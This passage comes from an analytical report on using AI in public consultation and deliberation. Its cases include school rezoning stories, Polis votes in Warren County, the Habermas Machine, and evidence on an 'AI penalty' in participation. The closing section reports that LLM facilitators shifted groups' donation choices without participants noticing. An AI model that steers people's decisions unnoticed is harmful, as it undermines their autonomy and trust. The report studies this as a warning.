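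These critics' main complaint was that the district ignored what they told it. Neither reading about another parent's experience nor more accurate citations would fix that. They wanted influence over the boundaries, which fits Thibaut and Walker's explanation of why people value a hearing better than Lind and Tyler's.

Two of the study's nine authors worked for the district, which had hired five others as consultants. The two employees, Frank Pantano and Effie McMillian, led the rezoning project, according to Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools' *Fostering Diverse School Project Team*. The consultants' laboratory at Northeastern University analysed the feedback, proposed boundaries and was due to prepare recommendations for the board. The team therefore had an interest in the consultation looking successful. It disclosed these ties and published unflattering results, including the citation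 score, but an independent group would be better placed to judge whether the stories helped.

### What the school board decided

In late 2025, a board committee reviewed maps that would move 11.7% of student addresses into new zones. By then, the district had heard from more than 18,200 people. Board members told staff to plan how to put the new boundaries into effect.

On May 12, 2026, the board approved the new boundaries by six votes to three. Diaz (2026), in *WS/FCS approves new residential boundaries for 2027-28 school year*, reports that some members doubted the district could manage such a big change while recovering from a financial crisis. Pantano responded by arguing that the old boundaries wasted money on extra routes and drivers, so changing them would save work. The district's own account, Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools' *Board of Education Wrap-Up*, lists the expected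 benefits: 1.19 fewer miles per bus route, fewer students separated from their classmates when they change schools, and a 5.1% improvement in socioeconomic diversity.

Neither account of the meeting mentions the stories. Board members may have read them privately, and the four who had sat on the project's steering committee could have known the feedback well. Residents' comments could also have influenced the result without the stories, because the laboratory that wrote the stories used the same feedback to draw the maps. The stories came at the end of the first round of consultation and told residents what others had said, so they weren't designed to help the board choose between maps.

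The new boundaries take effect in the 2027–28 school year. Affected families were due to receive a notice by October 1 and could ask by November 1 to keep a child at the current school, but only if they provided the transport themselves (Montgomery, 2026, *WS/FCS boundary notices bring school and transportation decisions for families*). That option probably makes the new boundaries easier to accept for a family with a car and a flexible job. In a district where about 57% of students are economically disadvantaged, many families may have no real choice.

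The district also knew from the notices exactly which families had lost their old school assignment. It could have included stories with a random half of the notices, then asked all these families whether they thought the decision was fair. That would have tested losers' consent among people with something at stake, which the MIT experiment couldn't do.

*Major turnover in store for WS/FCS school board* (Diaz, 2026) reports that seven new board members take office in December 2026, well before any student changes school under the new maps. The turnover is weak evidence of how voters felt about the boundaries, because the district's finances were also in trouble.

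### Bowling Green's million votes

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, had about 150,000 residents in 2025 and may have 233,000 by 2050. The county started the BG 2050 programme to plan for this growth. As part of the programme, Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, and InnoEngine, a local consultancy, ran a 33-day online conversation in early 2025. Adults who lived, worked or spent time in the area could anonymously suggest ideas and vote "yes", "no" or "pass" on other people's, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*.

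WKU Herald's *Startup Garden discusses AI's role in the future of Warren County* reports 7,890 participants, 3,940 ideas and 1,034,868 votes, an average of about 131 votes per person and 263 per idea. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* calls the conversation the largest town hall in US history. The turnout was equivalent to about one in 20 county residents. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* compares it to one in ten Bowling Green residents, but the conversation was open to the whole county and beyond.

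Unlike a town hall meeting, this format gave people little chance to explain themselves. Participants saw short, anonymous proposals, with no voices or life stories. A resident could learn that her neighbours wanted more sidewalks without hearing from anyone who had to walk to work along a busy road.

Polis, the opinion-mapping system, collected the votes, and Jigsaw's Sensemaker used Google's Gemini models to sort the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and summarise them. No AI interviewed anyone here either. Google Cloud, which promotes the technology, estimates that using these tools saved 28 days of work and reports that 83% of residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. The survey took place before there was a plan to judge.

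### What the county did with the results

Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes how the results passed through several groups before reaching the county's government. Volunteers in eight groups, covering subjects such as housing and public health, reviewed the public's ideas and combined them with their own. Each group wrote recommendations, which InnoEngine and a steering committee turned into nine priorities. They presented the priorities to the Fiscal Court, the county's governing body, on April 30, 2026, a year after the results came out.

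It is hard to tell how much the public's votes affected the nine priorities. Some, such as investing in learning "from early childhood through adulthood", are broad enough to fit almost any results. The first priority is a shared story for promoting the region, and the second is making the region a destination for new kinds of talent, including in technology.

InnoEngine and planning staff prepared *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026) from the votes and the groups' discussions. It reports that residents strongly supported sidewalks, farmland protection and building sewers and drains before new housing. They also wanted better-paid jobs and help for small businesses. But they were lukewarm about calling Bowling Green a "tech hub" and tended to dislike calling it an "AI capital". Some of the clearest opposition was to more billboards along the motorway.

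The analysis uses a "Consensus Index", which measures how evenly support is spread across groups of people who vote alike. Suppose 700 voters belong to one group and 300 to another. If 80% of each group supports new sidewalks, overall support is 80%. A new bypass would also have 80% support if everyone in the larger group wanted it and only a third of the smaller group did. An ordinary poll would rank the two ideas equally, but the index would show that the bypass is divisive. This helps planners see where there will be a dissatisfied minority, but not why those people object.

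The county intends to use these findings in its 2027 comprehensive plan, which will guide later decisions about zoning and public spending. The analysis is supposed to inform the planners' deliberation without replacing it. In summer 2026, staff and volunteers were still drafting the plan's goals, according to the planning commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

The government has a way to consider the votes, but they haven't yet led to a decision that anyone can accept or reject. The hard decisions will come when a landowner wants to build on farmland, or when the county has to choose which road gets a sidewalk first. Residents will be able to compare the finished plan with the published votes. For example, if the plan promotes Bowling Green as an AI capital, they will know that officials set aside the public's preference.

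### We the People

The turnout in Kentucky encouraged Jigsaw to try something similar nationally, as WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project* reports. Jigsaw worked with the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation Scott Rasmussen founded in 2024. In September and October 2025, they asked Americans what freedom and equality meant to them.

Power 107's news report *AI polling* describes the method most fully. A recruitment firm found US citizens who matched the population by sex, age, race and political affiliation. The organisers paid them and told them at the start that there would be three rounds. Participants answered in their own words and could vote for or against other people's statements. AI models, with human oversight, then condensed the answers into 27 statements.

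Napolitan Institute (2025) reports more than 2,400 participants, 2,700 hours of conversation and 1.6 million words, an average of a little over an hour and about 670 words per person. This gave people much more room to explain themselves than Bowling Green's short proposals did, and the project recruited a balanced sample instead of relying on whoever turned up. But the prompts were mainly about people's beliefs on freedom and equality, so unlike the MIT map, the project wasn't built around lived experience.

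The result that has attracted most attention is a rise in the share of participants who felt heard by fellow Americans. Jigsaw's chief executive, Yasmin Green, said it went from 40% beforehand to 68% afterwards (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling*). With 2,400 people, chance can't explain a rise that large, but it is hard to know what caused it.

The organisers report no comparison group. People who had just been paid to give their opinions for an hour might feel more heard even if no other participant had read them. The MIT interview had that effect on people who never saw the map. A fair test would include a second group paid to answer the same questions for an hour without seeing anyone else's answers.

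Drop-out could also raise the figure. Suppose 3,000 people start and 1,200 of them, or 40%, feel heard. If 600 of those who don't feel heard quit before the end, the share rises to 50% without anyone changing their mind. The organisers could rule this out by comparing the same people's answers before and after.

Other figures also rely on what participants said they felt. The Napolitan Institute says 94% of participants felt represented in the conversation. In Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, nearly 80% felt they better understood others' points of view, even when they disagreed. These are encouraging signs that people liked the process, but the second figure measures only whether they felt they had learned.

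### A declaration without a decision

Jigsaw had planned for the conversations to end in a declaration in July 2026, for the country's 250th anniversary. Rasmussen presented a Declaration of American Ideals earlier, on April 23, at a meeting of the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia. Napolitan News Service's *JUST RELEASED* (2026) announced it, but only members can see the full results and breakdowns on that site, which makes the findings harder for outsiders to check.

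Most of the 27 statements had more than 80% agreement. One was that the law should apply to everyone in the same way. Rasmussen concluded that America is a "10-10-80 nation" rather than one split 50–50, with small groups on the left and right rejecting the founding ideals. A woman in the audience doubted that such agreement would survive questions about gun control, immigration or January 6. Rasmussen replied that participants had been shocked by how much common ground they found. That didn't answer her question, because people who agree that the law should treat everyone equally can still disagree about whether a particular law does.

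Rasmussen also said that there was only one ideal that no congressional district opposed, which was about judging people by their character and not their skin colour. This means very little, because a sample with about five participants per district gives some information about the country but hardly any about a single district. If 80% of Americans agreed with a statement, and those who disagreed were spread evenly across the country, at least three of the five participants would disagree in about 25 of the 435 districts, purely by chance. If 95% agreed, there would usually be no such district or only one.

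No public body had promised to act on the declaration, though the society will put it on public display (Townhall, 2026). Nobody lost anything because nothing was at stake, so the project provides no evidence on whether feeling heard would help people accept a defeat. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Noveck (2025), who helped build a system for collecting outside expertise for the US Patent Office, criticised public consultations that amount to "conversation without consequences". She argued that they may create goodwill but rarely give institutions anything they can use. Her criticism applies to We the People, although the project may have had some value as a civic exercise.

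### Asking the minority whether it can live with the result

A Taiwanese assembly came closer to asking about losers' consent. According to an account archived by SayIt, participants discussed proposals in 45 rooms for about an hour. Language models then combined their ideas, and experts answered questions about the proposals' feasibility. By the end of the day, more than 85% of participants agreed that the proposals were very good. The others thought there were better ideas but could "still live with" the proposals. The organisers showed the results to the three parties in parliament.

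A government would want to hear that last answer from a minority, but it comes from a speaker who was describing the event favourably. Participants were also responding to recommendations, which are easier to accept than a law. They had talked with one another and questioned experts, and either may have mattered more than the AI's summaries.

Public bodies can hold binding votes with or without AI. Fort Collins put the assembly's plan that Lukensmeyer describes on the ballot. A council could do the same with a plan that came out of AI interviews, and give voters the recordings before they decide.

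## Will people take part in a process run by AI?

In a German survey experiment, people were less willing to join a public discussion if AI would help run it. The average drop was small, but it was much larger among people who consider AI dangerous, so participants could be mainly residents who are comfortable with AI. People who have taken part in automated discussions seem about as satisfied as those who meet in person, but they had all agreed to attend, so their views may differ from those of people who would decline.

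### The people who never sign up

Fulay and colleagues studied paid volunteers, and those who took the AI interview had to set aside an uninterrupted hour for it at a desktop computer. People who disliked the idea of talking to an AI could ignore the advertisement and would not appear in the results, so the experiment can't show how many people would refuse.

A city needs to know whether people will take part in a process run by AI. If residents who distrust AI stay away, the participant map will leave them out, and when they lose a vote, they can fairly object that nobody heard from people like them. Inviting residents by lottery doesn't solve the problem, because those who distrust AI can still decline.

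### The AI penalty

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany in February 2025, using quotas to match the population by age, gender, region and education. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running an online discussion, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included choosing participants, summarising contributions and checking facts. Three descriptions gave the task to AI and three to humans, in otherwise nearly identical words. After each one, people said how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be, for example whether it would be fair.

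| Share of answers above the midpoint | Humans do the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expect good quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

The researchers call this difference the AI penalty. On average, willingness to take part fell by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale (about 0.15 standard deviations), and expected quality fell by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). These effects are small, but an organiser would notice them, because for every 100 people willing to join a discussion run by humans, about 84 would be willing to join one run by AI.

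The design may slightly exaggerate the penalty because everyone read about both AI and human moderators, which encourages comparison. A real invitation would describe only one kind of moderator.

The survey also asked people with little or no interest in the AI versions to explain why. Of these 761 people, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. (An OpenAI model sorted their answers into categories.)

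### A new deliberative divide

The penalty depended heavily on what people already thought of AI. The drop in willingness grew by 0.13 points for each extra point on a scale of how risky they considered it. Willingness would fall by about 0.56 points for someone two points above the average on that scale, and hardly at all for someone two points below. The penalty was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI and among those who thought it could develop human qualities, such as a sense of humour. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

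Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide", in which participation depends on people's beliefs about AI. This would add to the existing difficulty of recruiting people with little interest in politics, which the study found whether AI or humans ran the discussion.

Suppose half of a city's residents worry about AI and half don't. With human moderators, 47% of each group would volunteer. With AI moderators, 47% of the unworried residents would still volunteer, but only 33% of the worried ones would, so worried residents would make up 41% of the volunteers instead of 50%. The city could balance its volunteers by age, sex and education and still miss this gap unless it also asked them about AI. The gap would matter most when the decision concerns technology. In Warren County, for example, residents tended to dislike the label "AI capital", and an AI interviewer might have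 put off some of the people who disliked the label most.

The researchers say the divide cuts across education and social background, but their evidence for this is limited. Income and education didn't predict willingness even for discussions run by humans, perhaps because saying yes in a survey requires no time or money. They also acknowledge that they don't know how attitudes to AI vary across society. If distrust is more common among, say, older people, the divide over AI will partly follow an existing social divide.

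Greater familiarity with AI may not remove the penalty. People who used AI more often were less put off by it, but only by 0.03 points per step on the usage scale, and they expected no better quality from it than others did.

### Britain and the United States

The same two researchers ran a related experiment with 1,800 people in each of two other countries in February and March 2026. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), participants named a political issue that mattered to them and then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to contact people like them. The contact would come from either a human or a chatbot, and its purpose would be either to inform or to persuade. These were the effects of using a chatbot, in points on seven-point scales:

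| Outcome | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Intention to avoid future campaigns | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55 | 0.48 |

People thought worse of the chatbot and of the campaign using it, but they were just as willing to talk to it. The 95% intervals for willingness rule out an average drop as large as the one in Germany. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that willingness had little room to fall, since few people want to hear from their opponents. That can't be the whole explanation, because an openly persuasive purpose lowered willingness by 0.23 points in Britain.

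A campaign is also a poor stand-in for a city consultation. The closest match is contact meant only to inform. For that kind of contact, the British estimates imply that the chatbot lowered willingness by about 0.23 points, though this could be due to chance. Damage to people's opinions was also generally greater when the contact was informational. A city that seems neutral may therefore have more goodwill to lose than a campaign, and it might not notice the loss if it counted only sign-ups.

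AI may also attract some people. In Britain, the more people tended to avoid political conversations, the more favourable the chatbot's effect on their willingness to take part. The American result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. This pattern fits the comments of MIT participants who felt more at ease with an AI. A city that used AI could bring in some shy residents but put off others who distrust it.

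### Learning that AI wrote the story

Residents may also discover AI's role only after they have taken part. The StoryBuilder experiment, which showed parents composite stories or raw comments about school boundaries, included a test of this. After the parents had rated what they read, Overney and colleagues asked whether they thought AI had written it:

| What parents had read | Suspected AI |
|---|---|
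| Raw excerpts from residents' comments | 28% |
| Opinion-heavy AI stories | 33% |
| Experience-heavy AI stories | 39% |
| Mixed AI stories | 48% |

The 28% who suspected AI were wrong, since people had written those comments. Across the three groups with AI stories, about 40% suspected AI, but with roughly 50 parents in each group, chance could explain the difference. Parents were therefore not much good at telling AI writing from human writing.

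The researchers then told the parents whether their excerpts came from real people. Many of those whose excerpts did not said this changed nothing, because the views still seemed typical of real people. Others felt deceived. One who had read experience-heavy stories wrote, "I feel I have been scammed", and one who had read mixed stories no longer valued them at all. Parents who learned that their excerpts came from real people often said this made the voices more trustworthy. Nobody rated the stories a second time, so it is unknown how much the disclosure would have lowered the ratings.

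Stories full of events earned more respect than stories full of opinions, but they also provoked some of the angriest reactions afterwards, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use composite stories to build respect. A reader who has sympathised with a mother in a story has more reason to feel cheated on learning that she doesn't exist.

### Why local residents minded less

The 21 people from the school district's own community reacted much more calmly. When a researcher explained how the team had made the stories, only five criticised the use of AI. One participant called it "a pretty good use of resources" for sorting through so much material.

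Overney and colleagues think context explains much of the difference. The residents knew that the district had collected thousands of comments, and many wanted to know what their neighbours had said. The parents in the experiment had no connection with the district. They were also told more bluntly that AI had generated the stories, and the explanation only implied that the linked comments came from real residents. Some may have concluded that the events were invented too.

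Human review also reassured the residents. Several said they were glad that people had checked the stories, and one approved because the team was "manually editing and changing" the AI's work. But reviewers had changed only a minority of the published stories. The residents may have been accepting partly because they overestimated how much of the writing people had done.

Politeness probably also softened the residents' criticism, since they were speaking to a member of the research team over Zoom, while the parents typed anonymous comments. But some residents still complained, including one who said, "I just don't trust something this important to be done with AI." A likelier source of bias is that the residents were volunteers, so people who wanted nothing to do with the project were missing.

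Context and human review seem the more convincing explanations because residents mentioned both without prompting, but 21 interviews can't separate their effects. Researchers could do that in an experiment by telling some readers only that AI wrote a story, and also telling others that it came from real comments, that a person checked it, or both.

### Sorting opinions and making decisions

Many of the residents wanted AI to tag, group and flag comments, but wanted people to make the final judgements about analysis and wording. StoryBuilder's AI went beyond this by also writing the stories. MIT participants similarly accepted AI for collecting and combining opinions but not for making the final decision, especially when the stakes were high. Some also wanted to know how the developers had built the system and tested it for bias, and one asked for a "trustworthy seal of approval".

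The Germans were less accepting. They were especially reluctant to let AI summarise contributions, organise arguments or add up opinions, the tasks researchers tend to consider most suitable for it. Fact-checking was the only task for which they rated AI about as highly as humans.

Differences in the questions may explain much of this disagreement. In the German survey, the alternative to AI was a human moderator doing the same task, and respondents weren't told that a human might take months or cost too much. The residents were thinking about a large number of comments that few people would otherwise read. People may prefer a human summary to an AI one and still prefer an AI summary to none. A city that wants to use AI should therefore explain what it would do otherwise.

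### Being represented by AI

Even people who are happy to use AI may lose out if others aren't. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, at least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points, which were worth money. Every player was human, but the screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, and players didn't know how others saw them labelled.

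In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled as human. The AI-labelled players joined agreements nearly as often (in 83.5% of rounds, against 88.2%), so most of the gap came from worse terms. They received less even when all three players agreed to the deal.

Some groups had read that the AI players were acting on behalf of a human. This barely narrowed the gap, which was £0.148 instead of £0.160, though the experiment couldn't rule out a modest benefit.

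Suppose Ruth is too busy to attend a meeting about the minimum wage and sends an AI to negotiate for her. The other residents might offer her smaller concessions than if she came herself. A city wouldn't notice this if it checked only whether everyone had a representative. People with the least free time are the most likely to need a stand-in, so the disadvantage could fall mostly on them.

The game was about dividing money, while real deliberation also involves reasons and sympathy. The finding is less worrying for the MIT map, which lets people hear Ruth's own voice, than for AI stand-ins that argue on people's behalf.

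### From survey answers to real turnout

Reluctance in a survey doesn't always predict whether people will take part. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. The software manages the queue of speakers, keeps groups to the agenda and privately encourages quiet members to speak. In an earlier comparison, the platform's participants were about as satisfied as people who had deliberated in person on a similar topic. As in Finland, a randomised experiment in Nepal found mostly similar changes of opinion online and in person.

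These results suggest that automation needn't spoil the experience, but they don't show that the Germans' doubts would disappear. The platform has no AI character that talks to participants, so many may hardly have thought of it as AI. More importantly, people put off by the automation could have declined to take part.

Gelauff and colleagues also point out that moving online changes who can attend, whatever people think of AI. It helps carers and people who can't easily travel, but makes attending harder for those with poor digital skills or no quiet room at home. Voice interviews would make the lack of a quiet room a bigger problem. The researchers suggest stipends for childcare, internet access or even renting a room.

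Newer research examines AI whose use is obvious to participants. Blank (2026), in *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly*, surveyed members of a German mini-public before, during and after a process in which they could ask a chatbot about the experts' information. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, randomly varied the use of AI in deliberations among about 400 Finnish students in spring 2026. Studies like these can show whether trust changes once people have used AI, but not how many people would have declined to take part at all.

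To learn whether people will take part, researchers need to observe how they respond to real invitations, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest. A city could send 20,000 letters, half offering an interview with an AI and half an interview with a person, and then hold the interviews as offered. If 5% accepted the human interview and the AI penalty found in Germany held, about 500 people would sign up for a person and 420 for an AI, a difference large enough to detect. A short survey of both groups would show whether the missing 80 were mostly people who distrust AI.

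## How does sharing experiences compare with other ways of using AI in deliberation?

Other systems show people one another's opinions on a map, write a statement that a group can accept, or manage a live discussion. There is good evidence that AI-written statements bring people's positions closer together, which the MIT map didn't do. Live discussion has better evidence of increasing knowledge and changing opinions. But researchers have rarely measured the same outcomes across these systems, so it is hard to say which one a city should choose.

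### Opinion maps without life stories

The Berkeley Center for New Media and the US State Department launched a predecessor of the MIT map, Opinion Space, in 2010. According to Slack, writing for the research institute CITRIS, visitors first moved sliders to show how far they agreed with five assertions. The software used these answers to place each visitor on a flat map, where people who had answered alike appeared close together. Visitors could then explore one another's written comments.

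According to Nieman Lab, readers rated separately how much they agreed with each comment and how insightful it was, so they could credit a good argument from someone they disagreed with. The software highlighted comments that people with a range of views had found insightful.

Goldberg, Bitton and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion space*, compared the map with a chronological list of comments. People read a similar diversity of comments in both versions, but those who used the map were more engaged, agreed more with the comments they read and respected them more.

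This is only indirect evidence about respect between opponents, because readers already agreed with some of the comments. The map also promoted comments that other users had liked, so its users may have read better comments. A fairer test of the map itself would have promoted the same comments in the list.

Opinion Space had comments but no life stories. A later system, *StarryThoughts*, added each writer's demographic identity to a map of opinions, partly to help readers see an issue from that person's position. The MIT map adds voices and experiences.

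Polis, the system Warren County used, relies on short statements and votes. Participants can't reply to one another, which leaves little room for insults. Polis records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Suppose four people vote on four statements about wages:

| | Pay at least $30 an hour | Exempt small firms | Set a lower rate in small towns | Review the rate every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
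| Ruth | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carl | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maya | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Daniel | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A real conversation may have hundreds of statements, too many to draw each as its own axis, so Polis uses principal component analysis to find the combinations of votes on which people differ most. In this example, the main combination is close to adding each person's votes on small firms and small towns, then subtracting their vote on $30. Ruth scores 3, Carl 2, Maya −2 and Daniel −3. In a real conversation, a second combination provides the other axis of the map.

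An algorithm then sorts people into groups. It starts with a few provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. In this example, it would put Ruth with Carl and Maya with Daniel.

The vote on yearly reviews doesn't affect the map, because everyone supports them. But organisers are often looking for this kind of agreement. To find it, Polis scores each statement by multiplying the proportions of each group that agree with it. In the earlier Warren County example, the sidewalks, with 80% support in each group, would score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while the divisive bypass would score 1 × 0.33 = 0.33.

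As in Warren County, Daniel would see that another group wants an exemption for small firms, but not that Ruth had to close her laundry on Saturdays.

Taiwan has used this kind of map in public consultation. In 2015, vTaiwan, a process that volunteers and officials developed together, used Polis in a dispute over how to regulate Uber. Supporters and critics of the company agreed on some points, such as insurance for passengers, and the government later adopted rules consistent with those points.

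Notes from a talk on SayIt, a transcript archive, recommend starting with urgent issues on which the government has no agreed position, since officials then have a reason to find out what the public thinks. They also describe Join, a related platform that relies on regulations requiring every ministry to have public participation officers. The government should respond to whatever common ground the public finds, but doesn't have to adopt it. This promise of a response addresses the main complaint of the North Carolina school district's critics. The notes give practical lessons rather than measurements, so they don't show whether people who lost these disputes accepted the results.

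### Writing a statement together

Groups use the Habermas Machine to try to agree on a text. Google DeepMind researchers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five.

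Suppose Ruth, Daniel and three others use it to discuss the minimum wage:

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private. On average, people wrote 65 words.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. The software chooses among them in its simulated election, which uses predicted rankings as votes. The voting rule prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.
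3. The participants read the leading drafts and rank them. The winner becomes the group's first statement.
4. Each person writes a private critique. Ruth might object that the statement says nothing about small firms.
5. The machine writes new drafts from the opinions, the first statement and the critiques. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first statement and the revised one.

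The cycle takes about 15 minutes. Ruth and Daniel see only texts that combine everyone's views, and they know an algorithm wrote them. They never speak to each other or read each other's words.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers set up 75 groups of six and trained one member of each as its mediator. The mediators could earn a generous bonus for writing statements their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

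The AI had a modest advantage over the human mediators, who were trained amateurs and had no chance to revise their statements after hearing critiques. A professional mediator might have done better.

The revision step seems to help. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favoured it just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine did not always use them. Groups ranked the statements higher when the machine had used the critiques.

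### Less divided, on average

Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their own positions before and after the process. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of the group on each side. A group of five that splits four to one (80% to 20%) has an agreement of 60 points, and a unanimous group has 100.

Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, agreement rises by 40 points when one person switches to the majority, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in one out of five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

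The researchers then recruited another 372 people who read and rated one another's written opinions but never received a group statement. Their agreement barely changed (−0.5 points). This suggests that reading other people's views wasn't enough to bring these groups together, while working on a common text seems to have been. Since the researchers recruited the two sets of people separately, some of the difference could come from who took part. In the comparison with human mediators, positions converged similarly when the human's statement won, so AI may not be essential.

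Another 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, used the machine in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support for a higher minimum wage rose from 77% to 85%, though the evidence for that shift is weaker. Views on Brexit didn't change. These sessions had no comparison group, and participants heard no experts.

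Most participants in AI mediation liked the process, according to a 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues. They usually reported feeling that they had affected the final statement, almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. Fulay and colleagues at MIT relied on the same kinds of self-reports.

### A text instead of a person

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people who each deal privately with a machine are not deliberating. He points out that these experiments didn't measure whether participants came to respect or understand those they disagreed with. The machine might find wording that everyone accepts without easing the tension between them.

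Tessler and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that private mediation protects people from social pressure but removes much of what builds trust and empathy in a conversation. They add that researchers don't yet know whether people need that trust to carry out an agreement. A group that has to run something together, such as a school board, probably needs trust more than strangers who answer one consultation.

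Other critics worry about minorities, although the machine's revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36% when they made up 29% of the total on average. The researchers estimated this weight with software that places texts on a scale from one side of an issue to the other. The estimate is approximate because the software's placements of participants' opinions correlated only 0.64 with the positions people reported.

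It is also an average, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that a minority could have influence across many groups and still have none in a particular one. It proposes a voting rule that guarantees a minority some influence every time by letting it block the statements it dislikes most. A third of the group, for example, could block roughly the third of possible statements it likes least, but couldn't choose the winner.

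### Live discussion run by software

Stanford's platform keeps the conversation between people and automates the moderator's routine work. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes it as "self-moderating". Participants meet by video, ideally in groups of 8 to 15, and see one another's faces.

Everyone's microphone starts muted. Ruth clicks a button to speak and has 45 seconds, while others wait in a queue that the whole group can see. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, for example to ask for clarification. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts the whole group. If Daniel has been silent for about three minutes, he gets a private prompt, which may mention an argument the group has neglected. Participants can also vote privately to move on to the next topic.

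Gelauff and colleagues explain in their 2026 chapter that the platform's AI transcribes speech, tracks which arguments have come up and flags possible abuse for a human supervisor. It doesn't summarise the discussion, correct false statements or look for agreement. The designers wanted participants to talk to one another instead of to a moderator.

Unlike the MIT map, this lets Daniel and Ruth answer each other. But a discussion leaves less time for stories. If everyone uses their full 45 seconds, a group of ten gets through about 13 turns in ten minutes, or little more than one each. Ruth could describe her closed Saturdays, but she couldn't tell her life story as she did in a 45-minute interview.

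A small group may also contain nobody with an opposing view. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 1,173 people discussed policies by text in groups of three. On federal funding for public broadcasting, 53% of the groups had no members who disagreed with each other. Larger groups make this less likely. If 80% of people are on one side, a random group of three has a 52% chance of starting out unanimous, compared with about 11% for a group of ten. The MIT map avoids the problem by featuring someone from each part of the support scale.

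The best test of automated moderation is the Finnish Citizens' Parliament, whose members changed their opinions in similar ways in person and online. The organisers assigned people to the formats at random and gave everyone briefing materials and a chance to question experts (Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*). The changes therefore probably came from the information and discussion the formats shared.

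Deliberation also seems to lose little when people meet online. Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* reports on a British trial that randomly assigned 280 people to online or in-person workshops with human facilitators. Participants rated the quality of deliberation about the same in both formats, with no clear difference, but the average rating was 4.76 out of 5, which left little room for either format to score higher. People enjoyed the in-person workshops slightly more (9.26 against 8.75 out of 10). Gelauff and colleagues say they haven't managed to reproduce online the friendships that form over coffee and shared meals.

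### When the AI joins the conversation

An AI facilitator that takes part in the discussion has more influence than one that only manages the speaking queue. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss how to divide real donations worth $7,200 among charities. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss each choice by text. In the main comparison, with 675 people, every group had one discussion without AI, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that asked questions and tried to prevent problems such as hasty agreement.

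The AI didn't significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed by the end of their discussions. Participants still preferred having it, and many said it made sure everyone was included. Yet they felt no more heard after discussions with AI (4.4 out of 5) than after those without it (4.5), and the imbalance in how often group members spoke hardly changed.

The AI also affected where the money went. The share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning AI and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but both results would still be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing nine charities and two facilitators. They suggest, based on the transcripts, that the AI sometimes repeated one person's unusual proposal and made it seem more important.

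Parisi and colleagues conclude that people trusted the process more when the AI was influencing the result. Their published questionnaire doesn't include a question about trust, so it is safer to say that people preferred the process. The finding is still a warning for cities, since people may like a facilitator that changes their decision without their noticing.

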